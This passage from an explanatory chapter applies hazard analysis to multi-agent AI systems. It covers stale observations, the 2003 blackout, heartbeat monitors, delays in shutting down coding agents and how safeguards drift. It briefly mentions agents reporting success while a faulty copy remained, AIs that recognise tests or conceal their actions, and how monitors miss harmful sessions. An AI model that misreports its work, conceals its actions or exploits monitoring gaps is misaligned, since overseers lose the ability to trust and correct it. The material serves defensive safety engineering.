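The outage later produced a different kind of error. While DynamoDB was unavailable, the AWS service that runs virtual machines built up a backlog, and new machines then received their network settings late. The system that checks the health of load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, put new machines into service before those settings arrived. Some health checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The automation removed healthy nodes from DNS, returned them when the next check succeeded, and removed them again when another failed. The extra work slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity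 out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers disabled that switch, and all the healthy nodes returned to service.

This fault was closer to misreading current information than to relying on old information. A failed health check was recent and correctly showed that something was not responding, but the automation treated missing network settings as a broken machine. Checking more often would probably have added to the load. For the timing problem, AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them. For the health-check problem, it announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail.

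### Why language-model agents are prone to it

The slow enactor was an exception, but slowness is normal for language-model agents. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, whereas an agent may deliberate for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *CoAgent* that an agent's context normally keeps old tool results unchanged and adds new ones at the end, partly because the model runs faster if it can reuse its processing of earlier text. An agent will therefore treat a value it has read as current until it reads the value again or receives a message about the change. Agents also tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole collection of files, which leaves them with more facts that can go out of date.

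Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live system that ran many small services. A repair agent had to find and fix every service running a faulty version of its software. A release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, called geo. The trial copy had to match geo's current version and would later receive a small share of the traffic.

| Time | What the agents do | Result |
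|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The repair agent lists the services | It finds three faulty ones, including geo |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's version | It gets the faulty version |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the trial copy | There is now a fourth faulty service |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list | The trial copy is still faulty |

Both agents reported success. If either had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up with the correct version. The repair agent acted on a stale list, but the release agent's reading was still accurate when it made the copy and went out of date 2.1 s later. The analyst should therefore also consider what happens to the results of an action if the facts it was based on change afterwards.

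The agents already changed different services, so separating what each could change would not have helped. A fresh reading was not enough either, because the repair agent's final check listed the trial copy, but the agent decided that the copy was outside its task.

An agent could avoid relying on outdated information by checking again whenever enough time had passed, but models have been poor at judging when to do so. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a user asks about something a tool has already looked up. For each case, at least five people judged whether the model should answer from the old result or look again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement. They averaged each model's success rates on the two kinds of case, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

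Without timestamps, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65 per cent. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often in both kinds of case. They also did this more in longer conversations, as if they were judging time by the number of messages. A general reminder that the environment might change had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and extra training greatly improved several small ones.

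Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still struggle when something changes during a task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 coding agents in *SWE-Shift*. They saved each agent's work partway through a programming task and had it continue from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once after a change that affected the task. The system using GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate without a change, 67.35 per cent, but its rate fell to 24.79 per cent after a change.

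One of the 12 groups of changes concerned stale evidence. The agent had information about an earlier state and needed to get current evidence before editing the code or accepting the work as complete. None of the 17 agents succeeded on both versions of any task in this group. Failing a single check counted as failing the task, so some agents may have written working code but failed because they didn't collect the new evidence that the test required.

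Skill at programming did not reliably help agents cope with changes. GPT-6 Astra completed about 30 per cent of the tasks it could complete without a change when one was introduced. The figure for Kimi-K2.6 was about 35 per cent, although it completed fewer than a third as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra without a change. Agents handled some changes better. When a user edited the code during the task, Kimi-K3 succeeded both with and without the edit 63.5 per cent of the time.

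### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A stale observation doesn't always lead to a wrong action. If the customer's order had totaled 120, the agent would have been right to offer free shipping under either threshold. The analyst needs to separate invalidating changes, which make a planned action unsafe, from harmless ones.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish harmless changes from invalidating ones using a safety condition *P*(*u*, *s*), which is true if action *u* is safe in state *s*. A change is invalidating if it makes this condition false. A harmless change can update the record the agent read but leave the condition true, or it can affect only something else. In their example, an agent reads that a saved copy of some data passed validation and plans to put that copy into use.

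| Type of change | Saved data | Opening the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidating | The validation result changes to "failed" | A robot enters the aisle |
| Harmless change to the same record | Somebody adds an audit entry | The board updates and still shows no robot |
| Harmless change elsewhere | The system writes a monitoring note | A robot moves in another aisle |

The condition is specific to each action. For example, a robot entering the aisle invalidates "open gate" but makes "close gate" more urgent. The analyst can usually take the condition from the context of an unsafe control action. In UCA-6, that context is "while a robot is moving in the aisle".

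If the designers treat every change as invalidating, the agents will keep abandoning safe actions and the aisle may become unusable [H-3]. Khan tested how often a stale value affected a decision by giving agents the old value and then the new one, with everything else unchanged. The decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an agent resolving a support ticket, and in none of 100 for an agent writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read. These results come from a few constructed tasks, but they suggest that the analyst should ask what each controller uses a value for.

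The age of an observation is also an imperfect guide. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied systems in which a language model must approve an action before it takes effect. An approval can be correct when the model checks the action but wrong by the time the system carries it out. The researchers used fixed rules to check whether actions from five simulators, including a sensor network and a system for dispatching computing jobs, were still acceptable later. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of the actions that were acceptable at first were unacceptable eight simulator steps later.

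The effect of the age of the controller's information depended on the system. In one simulator, the verdict on an action had changed in 16.5 per cent of cases after one step and in 32.7 per cent after eight. In the sensor network, it had changed in about 48 per cent after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. These figures also include unacceptable actions that became acceptable. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator, so the results can't provide a general time limit. The analyst has to work one out from how quickly the process can change.

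### Warning an agent or replacing what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell an agent that something has changed. Liu and colleagues compared this with stronger measures in 40 tasks built from questions that require facts from several documents. For each task, they altered a fact in a file, let the agent read the file, and then restored the original fact. The original answer was always correct, so an agent that relied on its earlier reading would usually get the question wrong.

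The strongest measure was Concord, a framework that links each observation in an agent's context to its source. When the source changes slightly, Concord corrects the observation directly. If the change is larger, it removes the observation and makes the agent read the source again.

| What happens after the file changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old observation stays in place | 20 | 15 | 24 |
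| The agent gets an alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must look at the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord manages the observation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Comparison: the file never changes | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The table shows correct answers out of 40. The records for GLM 5.2 show that alerts worked only some of the time because the agent did not always reread the file. It answered correctly in 17 of 18 tasks when it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of 22 when it did not. An analyst should therefore not assume that an alert on the control structure will change the controller's model.

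Concord also used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, than the other measures. With GLM 5.2, it used about 390,000, compared with about 663,000 when the agent had to look at each change.

The perfect scores need some caution because the experiment was small and constructed, and it tested answers to questions about files, not actions that could cause harm. Every change was relevant to the answer, so the results don't show how often Concord would make agents repeat work after irrelevant changes. The prototype detected only changes made through one editing tool. It also didn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that an agent had already based on the old observation. If the access agent had already concluded that the gate could open, it might keep that conclusion even after the board reading was corrected.

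Concord repairs the context before the model's next run, so it misses changes that happen while the model is generating a command. For some actions, a commit guard can catch these changes by checking the conditions at the moment the command takes effect.

### An age budget for the monitoring agent

For a physical process, the analyst can calculate how old an observation may be before acting on it becomes unsafe. Shraga and colleagues measure this age from when the system acquires the observation to when the action takes effect. Counting only from the agent's decision would leave out most of the delay.

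The monitoring agent has to stop a robot before it reaches a worker. Suppose the camera's software writes the positions of people and robots to a separate board every 2 s, and only the monitoring agent reads that board. A worker who walks in just after an update will not appear on the board for almost 2 s.

| Source of delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Board refresh | 2 s |
| Transmission to the agent | 0.5 s |
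| Deliberation | 4 s |
| Actuation of the brakes | 0.5 s |
| Total | 7 s |

A robot travelling at 2 m/s and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s start at opposite ends of the aisle and move towards each other. The gap between them shrinks by 3.6 m every second. Once the robot starts braking at 1 m/s², it needs 2 s and another 2 m to stop, and the worker walks 3.2 m in that time. To stop before they meet, they need a starting distance of:

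3.6 × 7 + 2 + 3.2 = 30.4 m

The aisle is only 20 m long. The robot would reach the worker after about 5.6 s, before it had even begun to brake.

The same figures give the greatest tolerable age. Braking takes up 5.2 m of the 20 m, which leaves 14.8 m for all the delays:

14.8 / 3.6 = 4.1 s

A camera that updated the board continuously would remove the 2 s refresh but leave 5 s of delay. The robot would begin to brake 2 m from the worker and hit them at about 1.4 m/s. The designers would have to cut the delay by at least another 0.9 s, probably by shortening the agent's deliberation. Alternatively, they could slow the robots to 0.9 m/s, at which speed the present 7 s delay would be just short enough to avoid a collision.

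The budget should use the longest possible delay, because the average hides cases like AWS's slow enactor. It should also use the fastest possible change. Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to a safety limit by the recent rate of change, and they warn that a sudden change can outpace the estimate. A calculation for the aisle based on the worker's recent speed would fail in the same way if the worker started to run.

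The 4.1 s limit is a best case, because it assumes that the robot and the worker start as far apart as the aisle allows. In the original sequence, the robot set off 1 s before the gate opened and could already have travelled 2 m, which reduces the limit to about 3.6 s. If a robot is within 5.2 m of the gate when a worker walks in and keeps walking towards the robot, even a stop command sent immediately would come too late.

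The budget also casts doubt on the earlier assumption that the monitoring agent misses only one dangerous encounter in 100. With a 7 s delay, the agent would not prevent a collision with any worker who kept walking towards the robot. If every worker did so, the aisle would have a collision about every 20 hours instead of every 2,000. Most workers would presumably see the robot and stop, but then the workers, not the monitoring agent, would be preventing the collisions.

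## Explaining missing and late feedback to people in charge

The warehouse supervisor can suspend an agent or restart a stopped robot, but relies on a screen that shows the status board and the monitoring agent's alerts. If the monitoring agent crashes, the alerts stop, and the screen looks the same as it does on a quiet day. A supervisor who then leaves the dispatch agent running has not ignored any warning. To explain such a case, the analyst has to trace the feedback that should have reached the supervisor and find out where it stopped.

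### Where feedback can fail

Feedback reaches the supervisor in stages. Something happens in the process, a sensor or agent detects it and sends a signal, and the supervisor receives and interprets the signal. The analyst traces these stages for each variable the supervisor needs to know.

| Failure | Example in the warehouse | What the supervisor notices |
|---|---|---|
| Never designed | No sensor tells the supervisor whether a person is in the aisle | Nothing |
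| Not sent | The monitoring agent reports the stops it orders, but not robots that stop by themselves | Nothing, until orders run late |
| Delayed | An alert waits behind 40 routine messages | An alert about an event that is already over |
| Averaged away | The screen shows only the average wait at the gate | A normal figure |
| Sent to the wrong person | At night, alerts still go to the day supervisor's phone | Nothing |
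| Silent | The monitoring agent has crashed | An aisle with no alerts |

Averages can hide serious cases. If 119 workers wait 2 seconds to leave the aisle and one waits 5 minutes, the average wait is about 4.5 seconds.

Leveson and Thomas add that a controller may receive correct feedback and ignore or misread it, or may assume a default value when none arrives. Controllers also commonly assume that an earlier command worked. If the supervisor tries to suspend the dispatch agent and gets no confirmation, the supervisor may assume the agent has stopped and send a worker into the aisle while it is still running.

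Missing feedback deserves particular attention because it gives people no reason to investigate. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) discusses the Texas City refinery explosion, an accident that involved inoperative alarms and level sensors but no AI.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The accident involved no AI. *August 14th Blackout*, the investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how two control centres lost track of the grid in northern Ohio. One belonged to the utility FirstEnergy and the other to MISO, the coordinator responsible for the reliability of FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

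| Time (EDT) | The grid | The control centres |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's estimate of the state of the grid becomes unreliable |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's operators receive their last valid alarm |
| 14:41–14:54 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and fails | Neither centre recognises the failure |
| 15:08 | | FirstEnergy's IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
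| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and fails | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree and fails | |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:04 | | MISO's tools are fully working again |
| About 16:06 | Failures begin to cascade across the grid | |

FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled while processing a single event. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly valid measurements, so the operators could have checked the lines by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. But the system had no way to alert them to that failure, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was working normally.

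Other feedback went to the wrong people. When the servers failed, they automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. After the restart, diagnostic checks showed every expected process running, and the IT staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

Some displays were also misleading. The paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. Screens that normally refreshed in 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds.

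The operators then dismissed better information because their picture of the grid was outdated. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP phoned to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of this, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Field staff, a nuclear plant and two regional coordinators also called that afternoon with information that conflicted with what the operators believed.

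MISO could have corrected FirstEnergy's view of the grid, but its own was out of date. It used a program called a state estimator, which combines measurements with a model of which lines are in service. At 12:15 the program gave a poor result because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to set the program to run every five minutes again, and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the program failed again because another line had gone out of service at 14:02 and the model still included it. At 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that this line was working. The program did not produce a good result until 15:41, the same minute the third line failed.

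A separate MISO tool for predicting overloads also assumed that the first failed line was in service, so it did not warn of what would happen if the second one failed. Both control centres were wrong that afternoon, for unrelated reasons, so having their own tools did not make them reliable checks on each other.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and it did not routinely study how the next failure would affect the grid. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The alarm failure still matters for a hazard analysis because it removed the operators' chance to act during the 36 minutes between the first and third line failures.

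### Checking that silence means safety

A heartbeat is a signal that a device or program sends at regular intervals to show it is working. If the signal stops, a separate monitor raises an alarm. NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires grid operators in North America to have a similar monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats as an example and adds that the monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor.

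Suppose the designers have made the warehouse's monitoring agent fast enough to stop robots in time. The agent sends a heartbeat every 10 s, and an alarm sounds after 30 s without one. Robots and workers overlap in the aisle about once every 20 hours. If the agent crashed at the start of an eight-hour shift and nobody noticed, workers would face an average of 0.4 overlaps without its protection. If the supervisor suspended the dispatch agent as soon as the alarm sounded, workers would be unprotected for only 30 s, which averages about one overlap per 2,400 crashes.

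The benefit depends on which part of the system sends the heartbeat. After FirstEnergy's restart, a heartbeat from the server would have shown that the computer was on, even though its alarms were frozen. In the warehouse, the monitoring agent should therefore send a heartbeat only after it has processed a new camera image. An occasional test alert that has to appear on the supervisor's screen would also check the agent's connection to the screen.

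Even then, a heartbeat detects only silence, so it could miss a language-model agent that processes every image on time and misreads all of them. It also does not show whether a particular reading is current. NERC's rationale suggests flagging any measurement for which the system has received no update within a set time. On FirstEnergy's charts, such a flag would have distinguished a steady load from a signal that had stopped updating. The analyst can set the time limit from the age budget for the command that depends on the reading.

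### A stop command that arrives after the harm

The same problems can arise when people supervise software agents. In their STPA of a generic AI developer, Carlucci and colleagues examine the safety team's command to shut down a running coding agent. One of the unsafe control actions they identify is giving this command too late, after the agent has already produced harmful output. They trace it to four general causes:

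- The team recognises the danger, but the organisation's decision procedure takes too long.
- The warning signal is delayed or lost on its way to the team.
- The signal reaches the team among so much routine data that nobody notices it.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the agent doesn't stop its effects.

Among the public sources behind the scenario, Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. This could combine with other delays. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change that automated systems put into use after 35 minutes. The monitor flags the change after 30 minutes, an analyst takes 10 minutes to read the alert, and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve the shutdown. The shutdown is therefore approved 20 minutes after the change went into use.

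| Arrangement | Time until shutdown | Before the change takes effect at 35 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| All three delays | 55 minutes | No |
| No approval needed | 40 minutes | No |
| Immediate flag, approval still needed | 25 minutes | Yes |

An organisation that investigated only the manager's delay would remove the approval and still be five minutes late. With other figures, the approval could be what makes the response late, so the analyst has to add up every delay from the first detectable sign to the moment the command takes effect.

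Carlucci and colleagues turn this into a constraint that the oversight system's "detection and intervention latency must be shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". This wording compares a time with a speed. A designer could instead test whether people can detect and stop a harmful action in less time than the action takes to cause irreversible harm.

These are possible causes, and the researchers had no operational data to show which of them occur. A language model generated about 250 detailed loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another model instance grouped them into general types. The researchers describe the result as a set of candidates that may be incomplete.

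### How safeguards drift while everyone does their job

A control structure that works today may work less well in a year, even if nobody breaks a rule. Carlucci and colleagues look for such changes with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. FRAM represents a system as a set of activities whose outputs affect one another. The analyst asks what happens when several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

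The researchers model the AI developer as having four main activities: a developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. Two background activities are providing the computing infrastructure and setting the policies. The researchers identify four ways this arrangement could gradually or suddenly lose its protective value.

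**Correlated drift.** The policies affect all four main activities. Under pressure to work faster, managers may grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision seems reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards. Suppose that permissions, review and monitoring each independently miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each miss rate rises to 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 get past. The managers of each safeguard would see their own misses double, but nobody would see the eightfold increase unless somebody was responsible for the total. The published frameworks do not identify who maintains the policies behind several of these controls.

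When the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. In the warehouse, a new dispatch agent might send robots in after 1 s instead of 4 s. Alerts and staffing levels based on the 4 s delay would be wrong from the new agent's first day, although every device would still pass its checks.

A coding agent reads existing code as a guide to its next task, and its accepted work becomes part of that code. Over months, more of the tests and documentation reflect its judgement. Suppose the agent routinely treats a missing sensor reading as "no robot in aisle" and writes tests that expect this result. Later versions of the warehouse software would pass those tests because they repeat the error. Reviewers would still get feedback from the tests, but that feedback would no longer be independent of the agent.

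An agent's explanation of its code can anchor the review. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended without asking whether it should do something else. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. On the control structure, the analyst can mark the explanation as feedback that the agent, as the controlled process, wrote about itself.

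The monitoring team provides a partly separate check, but its risk score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. According to Carlucci and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that examines sessions after they end.

The researchers derived all four patterns from public documents and did not observe any of them in practice. This is a serious limitation for FRAM, which relies on watching how people actually work. The method also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. It normally assumes that technology is predictable too, but the researchers had to drop that assumption for the coding agent. They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software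 quality management.

A developer could easily check some of the patterns. Records of permission exceptions, review times and the amount of agent-written code would show whether the safeguards were gradually weakening at the same time. Measuring how much an explanation influences a reviewer would be harder, but a developer could compare reviews made with and without the explanation.

### What a supervisor must know about an AI system

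Feedback can arrive on time and still mislead a person who misunderstands the system that produced it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists what a human controller's model of an AI system should include. The warehouse examples below show how a supervisor could be wrong about each item.

| What the model must include | Mistaken belief | Actual situation | Information that would help |
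|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The dispatch agent always puts safety first | Its instructions reward fast deliveries and mention safety only briefly | The agent's instructions and its choices when speed and safety conflict |
| Capabilities | The monitoring agent can stop any robot in time | It needs 7 s to start the brakes | Measured delays |
| Past behaviour | A year without collisions proves the agents are safe | Workers have been stepping out of the way | A record of near misses |
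| Updates | The access agent is the one that the warehouse tested | Its supplier has replaced the model | Notice of every change |
| Changed conditions | The tests cover current use | The tests had one worker at a time, and groups now use the aisle | A comparison of current use with the tests |

A supervisor will find it especially hard to learn an AI system's goals from feedback. Barrett and colleagues describe a system trained to pursue one objective when its developers intended another. If the two objectives produce the same behaviour in every test, the supervisor has no reason to suspect a difference until conditions change. The researchers also list the possibilities that the AI can recognise a test or conceal what it is doing, either of which would make its past behaviour weaker evidence.

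A supervisor who underestimates an agent's capability may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker agent, while one who overestimates it may assign work the agent can't do. If the agent acts faster than a person can respond, the supervisor has to predict its behaviour and set limits in advance, which requires an even more accurate model of the agent.

Barrett and colleagues do not analyze interactions between agents. A supervisor of a multi-agent system also has to know how the agents depend on each other. For example, suspending the access agent might seem a safe response to a fault, but it could trap workers already in the aisle [H-2].

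A supervisor's model can become outdated like an agent's, but usually over months rather than seconds. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, point out that organisations become complacent when nothing has gone wrong and people's beliefs may lag behind changes to the process. They recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes. Under that procedure, the warehouse would have to inform the night supervisor of an update, as well as the person who approved it.

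### When more feedback makes matters worse

People can process only so many alerts, and analysts who find a missing signal often want to add another. During the 2003 blackout, MISO's analysis showed several hundred potential problems at around 15:00. MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but these took too much work to use because operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

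A more sensitive monitor can reduce the number of real problems that people find. Carlucci and colleagues cite a public account of Anthropic's monitoring in which people review roughly 30 summaries a week. An imaginary company with the same review capacity has 10,000 agent sessions a week, ten of them harmful, and its reviewers choose alerts at random.

| | Less sensitive monitor | More sensitive monitor |
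|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Alerts a week | About 109 | About 509 |
| Harmful sessions found in 30 reviews | About 2.5 | About 0.6 |

The more sensitive monitor flags almost every harmful session, but reviewers find fewer of those sessions because the extra false alarms take up their time. Reading every alert at 20 minutes each would take about 170 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time reviewers. Ranking the alerts accurately by risk would help.

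Filtering reduces the workload but can recreate the original problem. If a filter wrongly discards a warning, the reviewer sees nothing and may assume all is well, just as when a monitor crashes. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a hazard when automated components alone decide which critical information reaches a person, so they require that people have access to unfiltered data. This helps little if nobody has time to look at it. Reviewing a small random sample of the discarded sessions would give some indication of what the filter misses.

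Sending an alert to more people can also backfire. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario in which each controller assumes another is dealing with a problem. If the warehouse supervisor and the site security desk both receive a missing-heartbeat alarm, the analyst should record which of them must suspend the dispatch agent, how soon, and who takes over if that person is away.

Over time, if false alarms repeatedly lead the supervisor to stop the robots, workers and managers may also become less willing to accept a necessary stop. The heartbeat itself should add almost nothing to the supervisor's workload. The monitoring agent sends one every 10 s, or 8,640 a day, so software should receive them and alert the supervisor only when they stop arriving.

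## Turning scenarios into requirements and safeguards

A loss scenario explains how harm could occur. The analyst turns each scenario into requirements, which state what the system must do, so that designers have something to build from and test against. The designers then choose safeguards to meet those requirements. Because a safeguard changes the control structure, the analyst must then check the new design for new hazards.

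### Writing a requirement that someone can check

"The access agent must use up-to-date information" would be an inadequate first attempt at a requirement for the scenario in which the access agent opens the gate on a stale reading. It sets no limit on the information's age, so no test could show whether the system complies. It also relies on the access agent, which has no way to learn that a robot is about to enter.

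A better version would be "The gate must stay locked to people outside whenever a robot can move in the aisle." A tester can send a robot in, request entry and see whether the gate unlocks. The requirement also applies whatever the reason for an unlock command, including a misread board or a mistaken supervisor.

Every requirement needs an owner, a person or team with the authority and means to meet it. Carlucci and colleagues found several controls with no owner in the frameworks AI developers publish. Each requirement also needs a link back to the unsafe control action and the hazard behind it. If a manager later proposes unlocking the gate sooner to save time, the link shows what the lock prevents.

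| Requirement | Owner | Link | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: The gate must stay locked to people outside whenever a robot is able to move in the aisle | Site safety engineer | UCA-6, H-1.2 | The gate unlocks during a test with a moving robot |
| R-2: A person inside must be able to get out within 2 s of trying, even if every agent has crashed | Site safety engineer | UCA-5, UCA-7, H-2 | A timed exit takes longer than 2 s |
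| R-3: No robot's drive may run in the aisle while a person is inside | Manager of the robot fleet | UCA-2, H-1.1, H-1.3 | A robot moves while a test dummy is in the aisle |
| R-4: The aisle must be available again within 60 s of becoming empty | Operations manager | UCA-1, H-3 | The log shows a longer delay |

The 2 s in R-2 replaces the *x* that UCA-7 left for the designers to set. The analyst should also compare requirements that affect the same device. R-1 and R-2 conflict, as UCA-6 and UCA-5 did, unless the designers provide a separate way out.

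### From requirements to limits on tools

Requirements written in ordinary language are often too open to interpretation for software agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting STPA to derive precise limits on the tools an agent can use. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. When a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The leak came from using the tools together, although each worked as its designers intended.

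The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice. From these values, Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. Emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending about a change. An agent might interpret "private" in many ways, so the researchers rewrite both requirements as rules about tools:

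- The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that are private to its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to each person attending.

Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply the rules. It could block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation or ask the user to confirm it. A strict setting might block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, while a looser one might hide unrelated events before the agent writes an email. To apply the rules, the software needs labels on the data and the tools. Doshi and colleagues propose that tool providers supply these through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

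The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a small formal model for sequences that violate a requirement. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence in which private data left in an email. With the rules added, it found no violation within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The researchers have not yet built the software that would intercept calls in a real system. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the rules would let a private appointment through if somebody had labelled it public.

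### Choosing where to intervene

Designers can usually meet a requirement in several ways. The table starts with the options that depend on the fewest things going right at the moment of danger.

| Option | Example in the aisle | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared danger | Build workers a separate path | Robots and workers can't meet, whatever the agents do | It takes money and space |
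| Give one controller sole authority | One controller decides who may use the aisle | No second controller can issue a conflicting command | A fault in it affects everyone |
| Check at the moment of effect | The gate lock checks whether a robot can move | It works even if the agent's information is stale | It covers only what the designers thought to check |
| Refresh the controller's model | The access agent reads the board again before acting | The agent makes fewer unsafe requests | The aisle can change after the reading |
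| Warn | The access agent receives the alert "robot entering" | It is cheap, and possible where no device can enforce a limit | Someone has to notice the warning and respond |

The order is a default, and most systems combine several options. Refreshing an agent's model is useful even when a lock is in place, because an agent with current information will have fewer requests refused. But a warning alone is weak protection against a serious hazard. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Concord, agents often kept using an outdated file after being alerted that it had changed.

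Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three ways to protect agents against changes that occur between a check and the action that depends on it. They used a GPT-4o agent and 66 tasks in settings such as banking and travel. Of these tasks, 56 were vulnerable to such changes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences of steps | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
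| Monitoring for risky pairs of tools | The monitor caught 25% of vulnerable reference sequences, and 14% when the agent planned its own |
| Fusing the two tools into one | The average gap between check and action fell from 1.70 s to 0.07 s |

With all three measures, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The study is small and its model is old, so newer agents may respond better to rewritten requests. The result for fused tools depends less on the model, because fusing removes the agent's processing time between the two calls. If another program changes the data once a minute at random moments, fusing reduces the chance of a change between the calls from about one in 35 to one in 860. That risk may be acceptable for a restaurant booking, but not for a gate that could let somebody walk in front of a robot.

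### Locks and leases

A lock gives one controller exclusive use of something until that controller releases it. If the access agent locks the aisle before reading the board, the dispatch agent has to wait. But locks can also cause a deadlock, in which neither side can proceed. Suppose a robot holds the aisle and is waiting for a packing station, while a worker holds the packing station and is waiting for the aisle. Designers can prevent this deadlock by making every robot and worker request the aisle before the packing station.

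An agent that crashes while holding a lock may never release it, so designers often use a lease, which is a lock that expires. It is difficult to choose a lease length for language-model agents because their response times vary so much. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent exclusive use of a shared document. If the finished edit doesn't arrive in time, the system treats the agent as gone, restores the last saved version and releases the document. An agent that was only slow therefore loses a valid edit. A longer lease would make this less likely but would make everyone wait longer after a real crash, and *Token Coherence* offers only rules of thumb for choosing the length.

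A slow agent can also keep working without noticing that its lease has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes this problem in ordinary programs. One program gets a lease and then pauses, perhaps while the computer frees unused memory. The lease expires, and a second program takes it and changes a file. The first program then resumes and overwrites the change. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can pause after the check. The network can also delay the write, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. A scheduler can reassign work when a lease expires, but the first worker may still be running.

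Something outside the agent also has to enforce the lease. *LeaseGuard* (2026) puts a conventional program between the agent and its tools. The program first works out which file or process each request refers to, so an agent can't avoid a lease by using another name for the same thing. It rejects any operation it doesn't recognise. If a request would affect another task's resources, the program allows harmless actions, limits those that would slow the other task and requires a special override for destructive ones.

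### Numbered permits

Kleppmann's remedy for late writes is to number each lease, so that the device receiving a command can tell which lease is newer:

1. The first program receives lease 33 and pauses.
2. Lease 33 expires, and the second program receives lease 34.
3. The second program sends its write with the number 34, which the storage server records.
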